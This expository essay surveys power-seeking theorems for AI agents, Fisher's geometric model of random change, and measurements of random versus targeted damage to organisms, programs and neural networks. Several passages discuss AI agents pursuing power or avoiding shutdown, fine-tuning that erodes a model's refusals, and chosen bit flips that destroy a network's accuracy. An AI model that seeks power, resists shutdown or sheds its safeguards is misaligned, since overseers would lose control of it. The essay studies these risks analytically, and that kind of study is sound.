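The condition also holds for a learner that has no model of the world and only remembers the rewards each action gave. A bandit problem offers several actions with unknown rewards. Turner and Tadepalli consider one with five actions, where the learner usually repeats the action that has given the best rewards so far but sometimes tries another at random. If it has 100 trials and experiments a tenth of the time, the chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − 0.1/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. If A is one action and B is the set of the other four, then whenever the learner tends to settle on A, swapping A's reward with that of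 any other action makes it tend to settle on B instead. The learner is therefore retargetable in four ways, so the arrangements of rewards that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least four to one.

A rule that always picks death doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because shuffling the utilities never changes its choice. A rule that always picks the apple survives every time, but that is the result of its designer's choice or luck. The theorem therefore has little bearing on fixed rules such as an ordinary computer virus.

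### Choosing an outcome and reaching it

A random chooser also tends towards larger sets of outcomes, so the tendency clearly doesn't require intelligence. But it is weak evidence of danger, because a property that a brilliant planner shares with a random chooser can't be what makes the planner dangerous.

The larger set offers power in the sense of having more options. Nobody in the Pac-Man example is trying to take those options away, so the example can't show that a rule would gain power over people. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they didn't yet understand formally when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else. They conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they didn't prove it.

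The random chooser can also reach whatever final outcome it picks. If you push the joystick at random instead, a ghost will probably eat Pac-Man before long. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Blind processes mostly take random actions rather than pursue a chosen outcome, at least until they find an action that works.

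Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this gap with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a rule that could reach any screen would leave the room for most reward functions. DQN, a well-known learning program from 2015, explores too poorly to get out, so it stays there however the values of the keys and swords are shuffled. But if a program could explore three more rooms and stayed in the first because keys were worth more than swords, swapping their values would make it leave to find a sword.

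The 2021 paper has a more extreme example. An agent starts at a fork, with a vast number of buttons to press at each point. On the left, half the buttons lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one button leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that presses buttons at random will almost certainly reach only the fifth ending there, so in practice it has more options on the left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where you could pick the winning ticket but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

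They suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent actually knows. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the fork has a power of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy endings, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. This measure is much more useful for thinking about blind optimisers, because an optimal planner can reach an outcome at the end of a long run of unrewarded steps, but a blind process is unlikely to.

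### From useful to catastrophic

An agent that could gain power might not try to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help with most goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue it. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe such as Carlsmith's depend on the strongest claim, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish it.

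The inference from "would help" to "will be pursued" is even weaker for blind optimisers, because they can't gather money today because it will be useful next year. But Thorstad's bank example depends on an agent having several goals that restrain one another. A program with a single score has no other goals to restrain it, so if robbing the bank raised its score, it would do it again.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control. An agent that wants to save the whales has a reason to stay switched on but may pose no threat to anyone. The objection seems right and applies equally to simple optimisers.

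He also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the danger is easy to remove. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see counting sheep as much the same as being off, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

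The Pac-Man table has the same weakness, because its result depends on which differences between outcomes we choose to count. If the game recorded which of four ghosts had caught Pac-Man, there would be four death outcomes and two fruit outcomes, and a death would be the best outcome in two-thirds of arrangements.

Thorstad's last objection is to shuffling values among outcomes. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more arrangements that favour crime, but these possible arrangements don't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the values an intelligent system learns from reasonably good training may be no more random than his own.

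A simple optimiser can't learn morality, so that part of his argument doesn't apply to it. But its score isn't drawn at random either, because engineers choose clicks or sales for a reason. We have to examine the particular system to find out whether clicks reward keeping options open. We don't need the theorem for selection among self-copiers, because variants that die out leave no copies.

### When agents would choose power

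In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds partly to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent always maximises its expected utility, but its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

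"A wider range" can mean several things, and Tarsney proves a different result for each. The table shows what the agent does when choosing between a stronger position and a weaker one.

| What the stronger position offers | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely than not to take the stronger |
| More than the weaker one in every direction | Takes the stronger with probability 1 |
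| A wider range, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to take the stronger |
| More in every direction after relabelling | More likely than not to take the stronger |

Survival usually fits the top row, because a dead agent can only do nothing, and a living one could do that too.

Many real choices don't fit any row. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can avoid this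 problem.

The problem shrinks as an agent nears absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, so nearly every agent of this kind would be tempted to seek it unless doing so had serious downsides or the agent's prospects were already good. Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less in a world of many competing powers. He also notes that one agent can have power without another losing it. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. They come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way.

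Tarsney's results apply poorly to blind optimisers, because his agents compare positions before entering them. The prospect of absolute power can't influence a blind optimiser that has never had it, and his model doesn't address whether the steps towards that power would be rewarded.

Turner now has doubts about his own theorems, for a different reason. Reward changes a network during training, but the trained network may end up pursuing something else, as the 2022 paper already warns in a footnote. Turner has since written that the 2021 paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's goal, and that the 2022 paper does so to a lesser degree. He was reluctant to publicise the later result because he thought it might encourage misguided worries about utility maximisers. He still considers the result informative about agents that choose actions by their consequences.

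If reward doesn't determine what a network pursues, shuffling the rewards may not shuffle its goals, and the theorems are a poor guide to large trained systems. This doubt hardly applies to the bandit learner, which is designed to settle on the action that has produced the highest reward. But that learner can choose only among five actions, and the theorem doesn't imply that it can find others.

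## Mathematical models of random change in a tuned system

A process without power can still do harm by breaking things that already work. Almost any change to a correctly set ten-switch lock spoils it, and a common argument extends this to every tuned system by comparing it to the top of a hill. Every step from the top leads down, and from a point just beside it most steps lead down but a few lead up. A complicated system can change in far more directions than a walker on a hill can. According to the argument, a random change to such a system is therefore almost certain to cause a medium loss, whereas a random step on the hill could bring a large loss or a small gain.

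### Steps near a hilltop

Simple geometry supports the argument. Describe a system by *n* numbers, such as the sizes of the parts in a machine, and suppose that one combination is best. The system is at distance *z* from that combination, and it works worse the larger *z* is. A random change moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. Let *c* be 1 if the step leads directly away from the optimum, −1 if it leads directly towards it, 0 if it goes sideways, and the cosine of the angle in between. The rule for the sides of a triangle then gives:

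new squared distance = z² + r² + 2zrc

Opposite directions have opposite values of *c*, so *c* averages zero. The squared distance therefore rises by exactly r² on average, wherever the system starts.

The result varies less as *n* grows. A direction in *n* dimensions has *n* components whose squares add up to 1, so each squared component averages 1/*n*. Since *c* is one of these components, its standard deviation is 1/√*n*, and that of the squared distance is 2zr/√*n*. With many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly sideways, and a sideways step near the top of a hill leads slightly down.

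The table shows the results for a system at distance 1 from its optimum that takes a random step of length 0.2.

| Dimensions | Average rise in squared distance | Spread | Chance of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 | about 1 in 10²³ |

In one dimension, a step is equally likely to raise the squared distance by 0.44 or lower it by 0.36. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every step raises it by between 0.03 and 0.05, so a medium loss is almost certain.

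### Fisher's geometric model

The last column comes from a model that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, describe it as follows. An organism has *n* traits, each with a best value, and a mutation shifts all of them at once in a random direction. The mutation helps only if it brings the organism closer to the optimum, which requires *c* to be below −r/2z. When *n* is large, *c* follows a bell curve, so:

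chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With z = 1, r = 0.2 and n = 100, the number in brackets is 1, so the chance is about 16%, the share of the curve above 1. With n = 10,000, the number is 10 and the chance is practically zero. If the step r then shrinks to 0.02, the number returns to 1 and the chance to 16%. The average rise in squared distance also shrinks, to only 0.0004, so less is at stake.

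Fisher concluded that complex organisms must adapt in small steps. But later biologists pointed out that a mutation with a tiny benefit often disappears by chance before it can spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

Even the mutations that selection keeps move an organism mostly sideways rather than towards its optimum. In *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model*, Blanquart, Achaz and colleagues (2014) modelled successful mutations in a population far from its optimum. Their formulas imply that in an organism with 100 traits, the movement towards the optimum is only about an eighth of the mutation's total length. The rest is small side effects on other traits. These do almost no harm far from the optimum, but they matter more as the organism gets closer.

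The table may understate the effect of complexity, because the total step is fixed at 0.2 however many traits there are. If a mutation instead shifts each trait by a typical fixed amount, the total step grows with √*n*, and the chance of improvement falls much faster. Hwang and colleagues note that this version has more empirical support.

### When the assumptions fail

Fisher's model assumes that performance falls smoothly and equally in every direction from a single peak. Real systems can depart from this in several ways.

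Some systems, such as DNA and computer code, consist of discrete symbols and so change in jumps. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) describes how researchers had to rework Fisher's geometry for such strings. They found that on a landscape that rises steadily to one peak, the best mutation rate falls as fitness rises. Dawkins's 28-character line shows why. If 14 characters are wrong, replacing one character at random with a different one helps about 2% of the time, does damage half the time and otherwise makes no difference. If only one character is wrong, the change helps once in 728 times and does damage 96% of the time. A smaller step would improve the odds in Fisher's model, but here one character is already the smallest step.

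Other systems have a few sensitive directions and many that hardly matter. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the sum of the curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. Curvature here measures how steeply performance falls away in each direction. If 10,000 directions all have the same curvature, the effective number is 10,000. If one has 10,000 times the curvature of each of the others, it is only about 4. Counting a system's parts can therefore greatly exaggerate how reliably random changes make it worse.

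The optimum can also move. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a chapter about improving on human biology, Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg call this "changed tradeoffs". They point out that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. This was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but matters much less where food is plentiful, so a change that natural selection would once have removed might now help. In Fisher's formula, moving the optimum ten times further away has the same effect on the chance of improvement as making the step size r ten times smaller. A new environment therefore makes improvements easier to find, but the chance that a random change is an improvement never rises above half, and the squared distance to the optimum still rises by r² on average.

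Bostrom and Sandberg describe another exception, "value discordance", which weakens the hilltop argument more. A system may be close to perfect by the measure that shaped it but mediocre by the measure people care about. In their example, a poor technician who could never design a car could still turn a new BMW into a crude rain collector.

Large language models are a real example, because their makers first train them to predict text, so they needn't be at a peak for any particular task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of such models (the numbers that training adjusts) and tested the results on tasks such as arithmetic and programming. In small models, nearly every change hurt performance, as it would at a peak. But in large models, a substantial share of random changes improved performance on a given task, and on some tasks most of them did.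 Fisher's formula can't produce a majority of improvements, because its chance of improvement never exceeds half.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that continues curves. When they trained it on several kinds of curve, some random changes made it better at continuing a straight line. When they trained it only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect at continuing them, and random changes did not improve it. So the hilltop argument held when training and testing used the same measure.

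Some gains in language models were superficial. In one test on school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola combined the best 50 of 3,000 variants by majority vote. About 19% of all answers became correct only because they were now in the required format, and about 12% because the model got the mathematics right. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a similar search found variants that did better on the same kind of problem in only 12 of 18 models. The search found no improved variants in any model for the three behaviours that only the narrowest regions of weights produce.

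The variants that improved most at one task also tended to get worse at others. A blind optimiser that scores only the first task would keep those variants without detecting the damage to the other tasks.

### Random and directed change

The same geometry shows how much more harm a change can do if something chooses its direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied programs that sort images into categories. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each category and compares the sums, so a flat boundary separates any two categories. The smallest change that changes the label goes straight to the boundary. A change in a random direction in *d* dimensions moves the image towards the boundary by only about 1/√*d* of the change's length, so random noise has to be about √*d* times larger to have the same effect. For one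 of the image networks in the study, √*d* is about 400.

The advantage shrinks quickly if the noise is slightly directed. Suppose an attacker receives *m* random directions in a space of *d* dimensions and can combine them in the most harmful way. The noise then has to be only √(d/m) times as large as the worst-case change. This factor falls from 400 to about 126 with ten directions, and to 10 when *m* is 1% of *d*.

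Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. They then tested four image networks on 1,000 images each. When the noise could use only between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average amount needed to change a label was within about 10% of the formula's prediction. They also made a network label a picture "pineapple" by adding a pattern of words too faint for people to see.

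A blind process can supply this small amount of direction without any understanding of the classifier, provided each attempt returns a confidence score and not just a label. The best of 1,000 random directions typically has a component towards the boundary about 3.2 times as large as an ordinary one's, which is roughly as good as the best combination of ten random directions. Resistance to random noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to a blind optimiser.

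The gap between random and directed change is larger still when only a few directions matter. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider why a language model that refuses dangerous requests can stop refusing after further training on harmless material, such as mathematics tutoring. They first calculate that if the further training were a random step, the expected loss would be half the squared length of the step multiplied by the average curvature over all directions. Suppose a model has a billion weights and its safe behaviour depends on only 1,000 directions, all equally sensitive. A random step would then do a millionth of the damage of an equally long step within those directions, so the near-certain loss would be tiny, compared with the medium loss in the hilltop argument.

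But training isn't random, because it follows the slope of its objective. Springer and colleagues argue that even if training at first avoids the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task can bend its path towards them. They prove that, under their conditions, the loss of safe behaviour grows early on with at least the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by at least 16. The proof assumes an idealised model whose safe behaviour starts out perfect, but it shows why a calculation for random change can understate the danger from a process that optimises something else.

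### Improving from changes that all do damage

Dailey and colleagues found that a blind optimiser won't necessarily get stuck near the top of the hill in the hilltop argument, even when all the variants it tries are worse. They studied evolution strategies, a training method that makes many randomly altered copies of a model and scores each one. The method then adds up the alterations, giving positive weight to copies that scored above the group's average and negative weight to those below, and moves the original model a small distance in the resulting direction.

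In their main experiments, the researchers trained a language model with about 7 billion weights to solve small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. The training ran for 500 rounds, each using 30 altered copies of the model. At first, many copies did better than the original. Later, almost all the copies in each round did worse, yet the original kept improving.

Fisher's model helps to explain this. In the example with 10,000 dimensions and a step of 0.2, one variant might raise the squared distance by 0.036 and another by 0.044. Both are worse than the original, but the first step points slightly towards the optimum and the second slightly away from it. A step of 0.01 in the first direction would reduce the squared distance by 0.0001. The full step fails only because it goes too far sideways. The length of the step adds almost the same amount to the squared distance for every variant,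 so comparing the variants with one another shows which directions are good.

Averaging helps further, because the copies' movements in irrelevant directions partly cancel while their useful movements add up. Even after averaging, Dailey and colleagues calculate, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. This does little harm because most directions barely affect the model's performance.

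Smaller alterations produced some copies that beat the original, but training made less progress because random variation in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Taking a small step towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging.

This method doesn't involve predicting what an alteration will do, so it still counts as blind. But it has to test the bad variants somewhere. The researchers could throw away 30 damaged copies of a language model without harming anyone, whereas if a process experimented on a working power grid, every failed trial would harm the grid's users. A blind optimiser could improve such a system in the long run but do a lot of harm in the process.

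### Repair

So far each system has taken one step at a time, but real systems are continually damaged and repaired. Suppose a system starts at its optimum and takes a random step of length *r* each period. The steps have no preferred direction, so each adds r² to the mean squared distance from the optimum. After 1,000 periods without repair, that mean is 1,000r².

Now suppose that repair removes a tenth of the displacement at the start of each period. This leaves 0.9 of the displacement and 0.81 of its square, so if *D* is the mean squared displacement:

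new D = 0.81D + r²

D levels off at r²/0.19, or about 5.3r², and stays there however long the system runs. Even if repair removes only 1% of the displacement each period, D levels off near 50r².

Directed damage is much harder to contain than random damage. If every step goes the same way, the displacement under the stronger repair settles at 10*r*. Its square settles at 100*r*², which is 19 times the figure for random steps of the same size. Without repair, the square reaches a million *r*² after 1,000 periods. A weak process without intelligence can therefore do more harm than much larger random shocks if it keeps pushing a system in one direction.

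If repair stops for 100 periods, random steps add 100r² to the usual level. Once repair resumes, the excess falls by 19% per period and drops below r² after 22 periods. The system recovers fully unless it has passed a point beyond which it can't be repaired. If it fails permanently at 50r², the interruption will probably destroy it, although it could have run almost indefinitely with continuous repair.

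This calculation assumes that repair keeps working and that something preserves a record of the correct state, such as a backup or the second strand of DNA. It also assumes that the damage per period stays the same, but the damage increases when something copies itself faster than people can remove it.

Some drift doesn't need repair. Dailey and colleagues cite measurements of language models trained with evolution strategies. The total movement of the weights matched the formula for unrepaired random steps to within a few per cent, yet the models still performed well because nearly all the movement was in directions that had little effect on performance.

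### Tuning against expected shocks

Repair returns a system to a fixed optimum, but that optimum may depend on which shocks the designers expected. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for the way tuning a system to withstand expected shocks makes it fragile to unexpected ones.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrate this with a forest on a square grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If trees are placed at random, the yield rises with their density until most of them form one connected mass. Beyond that point a single spark can burn nearly every tree, so denser planting lowers the yield.

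A designer can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle used a simple procedure that adds one tree at a time, always on the square that gives the highest expected yield. On a 32-by-32 grid, this achieved yields above 0.9. Firebreaks appear even though the procedure has no rule for making them, and they are closest together where sparks are most likely.

The tradeoff is that fires are larger where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a version of the model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. In a two-dimensional forest, the best area for a patch between firebreaks is proportional to *p*^(−2/3), where *p* is the likelihood of a spark there. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches should therefore be 100 times larger.

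Suppose sparks are 1,000 times as likely in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. A tuned design might have western patches that each cover 0.1% of the forest and eastern patches that each cover 10%. The table compares this design with one that has the same total length of firebreak but patches of equal size.

| Where the spark lands | Average loss, tuned forest | Average loss, equal patches |
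|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the west, as expected | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| Anywhere with equal likelihood | 5% | 0.33% |
| Always in the east | 10% | 0.33% |

The tuned forest loses a third as much as the other forest when sparks land where the designer expected, but about 15 times as much when they land anywhere. It is also sensitive to small flaws. One tree growing in a firebreak between two eastern patches would let a fire burn both, which together make up 20% of the forest.

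An arsonist with a map would start fires in the east. A blind optimiser that dropped sparks at random and repeated whatever burned most would find the east without a map, because half of its sparks would land there by chance. The tuning has made the worst outcome very easy to find for anything that doesn't follow the expected pattern.

Carlson and Doyle suggest that power grids, computer networks and living cells have the same combination of strength and fragility. They also stress that the forest model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system, and it doesn't match real forests very well. Newman and colleagues calculate that fires above a given size should become about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold, but records of real forest fires suggest they become only about three times rarer. The model is better evidence that tuning can create this kind of fragility than that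 tuning explains any particular disaster.

Dividing control can reduce the fragility. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divided the forest among separate owners who each pursued their own yield. With many owners, the firebreaks matched the expected pattern of lightning less closely. The forest still did well under that pattern, partly because neighbouring owners ended up protecting one another. In some cases it was also not very fragile when the pattern changed.

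A single designer can get a similar benefit by giving up a little yield. Newman and colleagues changed the goal so that large losses counted more than in proportion to their size. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger caution, while very large fires became much rarer. They expect the smaller patches to limit the damage from flawed firebreaks and unexpected sparks as well, although they didn't test this. A designer can choose such caution before the first disaster, whereas they suggest that blind evolution might just maximise yield, though over long periods selection might favour the more cautious designs because they survive rare events.

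## Measurements of random damage to organisms, programs and networks

According to the hilltop argument, a random change to a complicated tuned system will almost certainly cause a medium-sized loss. Researchers can check this by damaging real systems at random and measuring the effects. Biologists have the most data, because they can follow thousands of mutations in a single experiment, but people have also made random changes to computer programs, neural networks and maps of the internet.

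### Mutations in dengue virus

The genome of dengue virus is a string of about 10,700 letters. Each letter can change into any of three others, which gives 32,166 possible single-letter mutations. In *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*, Dolan, Taguwa and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the effect of every one. They grew the virus in human liver cells or in mosquito cells, moved a sample to fresh cells nine times, and sequenced the population along the way. They ran the experiment twice for each cell type. Their method could detect a mutation present in only one genome in 60,000, and in places one in 600,000.

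They needed this sensitivity because harmful mutations stay rare. Copying errors produce each mutation at a steady rate, so a neutral mutation, which has no effect, slowly builds up as the virus reproduces. A lethal mutation never becomes more common than the error rate, because genomes that carry it leave no descendants. Other harmful mutations build up more slowly than neutral ones, and beneficial ones build up faster.

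Between 8 and 12% of the mutations were lethal, 25–28% were clearly harmful and only 0.5–1.5% were clearly beneficial. The remaining 60% or so had no detectable effect, although some may have done slight harm. The hilltop argument is therefore right that random changes are more likely to do harm than good, since damaging mutations outnumbered beneficial ones by at least 20 to one. But it is wrong about the size of the effects, because most mutations had no detectable effect and about one in ten was lethal.

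Dolan and colleagues estimate that each time dengue virus copies its genome, the copy has a 40–50% chance of gaining a harmful mutation and a 0.2–0.3% chance of gaining a beneficial one. Throughout the experiment, harmful mutations kept the population's average fitness at roughly half what it would otherwise have been. But average fitness still rose above its starting level after four or five moves to fresh cells, because the few genomes with beneficial mutations multiplied faster than the rest. Without selection, the same copying errors would have steadily reduced the virus's fitness.

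The virus got better at growing in the kind of cell it was kept in and worse at growing in the other kind. Most of the damaging mutations were the same in both, because a mutation that breaks the virus's copying machinery harms it in either. The beneficial mutations mostly differed. In mosquito cells, for example, two mutations spread that each stop the cell from attaching a certain sugar to the virus's outer protein, but losing that sugar didn't help the virus in human cells.

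### Hidden damage in proteins

A longer experiment on a single protein found much more harm. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* (Rockah-Shmuel, Tóth-Petróczy and Tawfik, 2015) studied a bacterial enzyme that marks DNA at a particular four-letter sequence. Another enzyme cuts the DNA wherever that mark is missing. The researchers introduced random errors into the gene for the marking enzyme, put the altered genes into bacteria on small rings of DNA, and later exposed the rings to the cutting enzyme. Rings with a working gene had been marked and survived, while rings with a broken gene were cut up. The surviving genes then received about two more mutations each, and the process ran for 17 rounds.

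Single-letter errors can cause 1,957 different amino-acid changes in this enzyme. About 67% of these changes were clearly harmful, and another 16% were probably harmful.

This figure is higher than the one for dengue partly because it leaves out mutations that don't alter the protein, which are usually harmless. A shorter experiment would have missed much of the damage, because most of the harmful mutations were still common in the early rounds and became rare only by the 17th. Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues note that in other laboratory tests, proteins often tolerate most changes, even at positions that hardly vary in nature. In one such protein, Hsp90, some of these changes looked harmless until researchers made cells produce less of it, because the cells had been making enough to hide the damage.

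Tests on many different proteins show a similar pattern. Kemble, Nghe and Tenaillon (2019), in *Recent insights into the genotype–phenotype relationship from massively parallel genetic assays*, report that mutations typically fall into two clusters, one with almost no effect and one that is highly harmful, with very few beneficial mutations. A popular explanation is that a protein has to fold into the right shape to work, and most proteins are more stable than they need to be. If ΔG is the energy of folding, which is more negative for a more stable protein, then:

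share of molecules folded = 1 / (1 + e^(ΔG/0.62))

The energy is in kilocalories per mole, and 0.62 is the typical thermal energy at the temperature in question. Kemble and colleagues use a protein with a ΔG of −3 as an example. The table shows what happens as mutations make it less stable.

| Stability lost | Share of molecules folded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 17% |
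| 5 | 4% |

A mutation that reduces stability by one unit barely affects the original protein. After two similar mutations, the same change lowers the share of protein molecules that are folded from 83% to 50%. A system can therefore absorb damage by using up its margin of safety, and testing one change at a time won't show how little margin is left.

The proportions also depend on how well the system suits its surroundings. In their review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) conclude that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and few are beneficial, but that the balance shifts with the environment and the other mutations present. New mutations tend to have worse effects in organisms that are already fitter, as Fisher's model suggests. Kemble and colleagues describe an experiment in which yeast depended on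 one of three versions of an enzyme. The cluster of nearly neutral mutations shifted towards the beneficial side, which indicated that none of the versions was ideal for the conditions.

The kind of error also matters. Bacteria make some kinds of copying error more often than others, and Li and colleagues describe experiments that altered this bias in *E. coli*. Strains that made more of the normally rare errors had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. A likely reason is that selection has already used up many of the improvements that common errors can produce. A tuned system may therefore gain more from a kind of random change that has been rare in its past than from one that has been common.

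### Random edits to computer programs

Software survives random edits about as well as a protein does, despite its reputation for being brittle. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2018), Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested 22 programs, including file compressors, web servers and simple sorting routines. They copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code at random, making at least 200 altered versions of each program with each kind of edit. They edited only code that the program's tests run, because changes elsewhere would pass automatically. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

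These edits are fairly gentle, since they rearrange working code instead of inserting random characters. The result also depends on the tests, which may not check everything that users care about. In the small sorting programs, where the tests ran every instruction, about 27% of altered versions passed. About 44% passed in the larger programs, where the tests ran only about 38% of the code on average. For one audio encoder, 22% of edits to the compiled instructions passed one set of tests and 72% passed another. Weak tests probably explain some of the apparent robustness, but not all of it. When the researchers examined 35 passing versions of one sorting program by hand, all still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and others repeated a calculation or changed a value the program never used again.

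The researchers also tested that program much less strictly, checking only that it ran without crashing. Almost 85% of altered versions passed, compared with about 27% under the full tests. So more than half of the edits must have produced a program that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Such faults are harder to notice than a crash, and in trading software they can be very expensive.

A later replication found less tolerance. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (Harrand, Allier and colleagues, 2019) tested random edits to six widely used Java libraries with large test suites. Of the 98,225 altered versions that compiled, 23.9% passed all the tests, with rates for individual libraries from 15.7% to 30%. About 52% of additions passed, compared with 22% of deletions and 15% of replacements. Schulte and colleagues had counted versions that didn't compile as failures, and by that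 standard 13% of the 180,207 Java versions generated survived. Harrand and colleagues suggest that Java's stricter rules about data types may leave less room for alternatives.

Edits passed at almost the same rate however many tests ran the edited code. Harrand and colleagues take this as evidence that the tolerance is real, and some of the versions they examined by hand support this. For instance, a function that produces identifying numbers for stored items can use many different formulas equally well. But other versions contained bugs that the tests missed. Tests can run code thousands of times without checking whether it did its job. For example, one edit removed almost the whole body of a function that converts data types into a form suitable for storage. The tests ran the function about 6,000 times, in 624 test cases, and every one passed.

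Individually harmless edits don't stay harmless in combination unless something removes the versions that fail. About 26% of random edits to one compiled sorting program passed its tests. If the effects were independent, a version with ten random edits would pass about once in 700,000 attempts. Schulte and colleagues instead discarded every version that failed and edited the survivors again. They reached versions 250 edits away from the original that still passed, although the program had fewer than 200 instructions. The survivors also became more tolerant of further edits.

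Random edits occasionally fixed bugs. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 randomly edited versions of each that passed tests that didn't reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one version repaired it. Finding the repair still required a test that could distinguish it from thousands of useless changes.

### Flipped bits in neural networks

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compares random and targeted damage to a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories and stores its weights in 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 chosen bits reduced it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

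That contrast depends on how the network stores its weights. Here each weight was an 8-bit whole number, so a flip could change it only within a limited range. In the common 32-bit format for decimals, flipping one particular bit multiplies or divides the weight by about 10³⁸. When the researchers flipped that bit in a single randomly chosen weight, the network failed. That bit is one of 32 in each weight, so a hundred flips at random positions would hit at least one such bit about 96% of the time. Random flips can therefore be almost harmless or almost certain to cause failure, depending on a storage format that has nothing to do with what the network has learned.

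In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped only sign bits, which changes a weight from positive to negative or the reverse. Many of the 48 image classifiers they tested lost little accuracy even after 100,000 random flips, but two chosen flips removed 99.8% of one well-known classifier's accuracy. Two chosen flips also reduced a large language model's accuracy from 78% to 0%. The 100,000 random flips were in image classifiers, so the study doesn't show that the language model could survive as many. The contrast within image classifiers fits the √d result for noise in images, because random damage mostly has little effect where it falls.

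Random bit flips in language models also do little harm on average. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 sets of questions, flipping one random bit while the model worked on each answer. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points on multiple-choice questions and five on tasks such as writing code. Most errors faded as they passed through the model because later layers partly corrected them. Errors in the last three or four layers did more damage because few layers remained to correct them.

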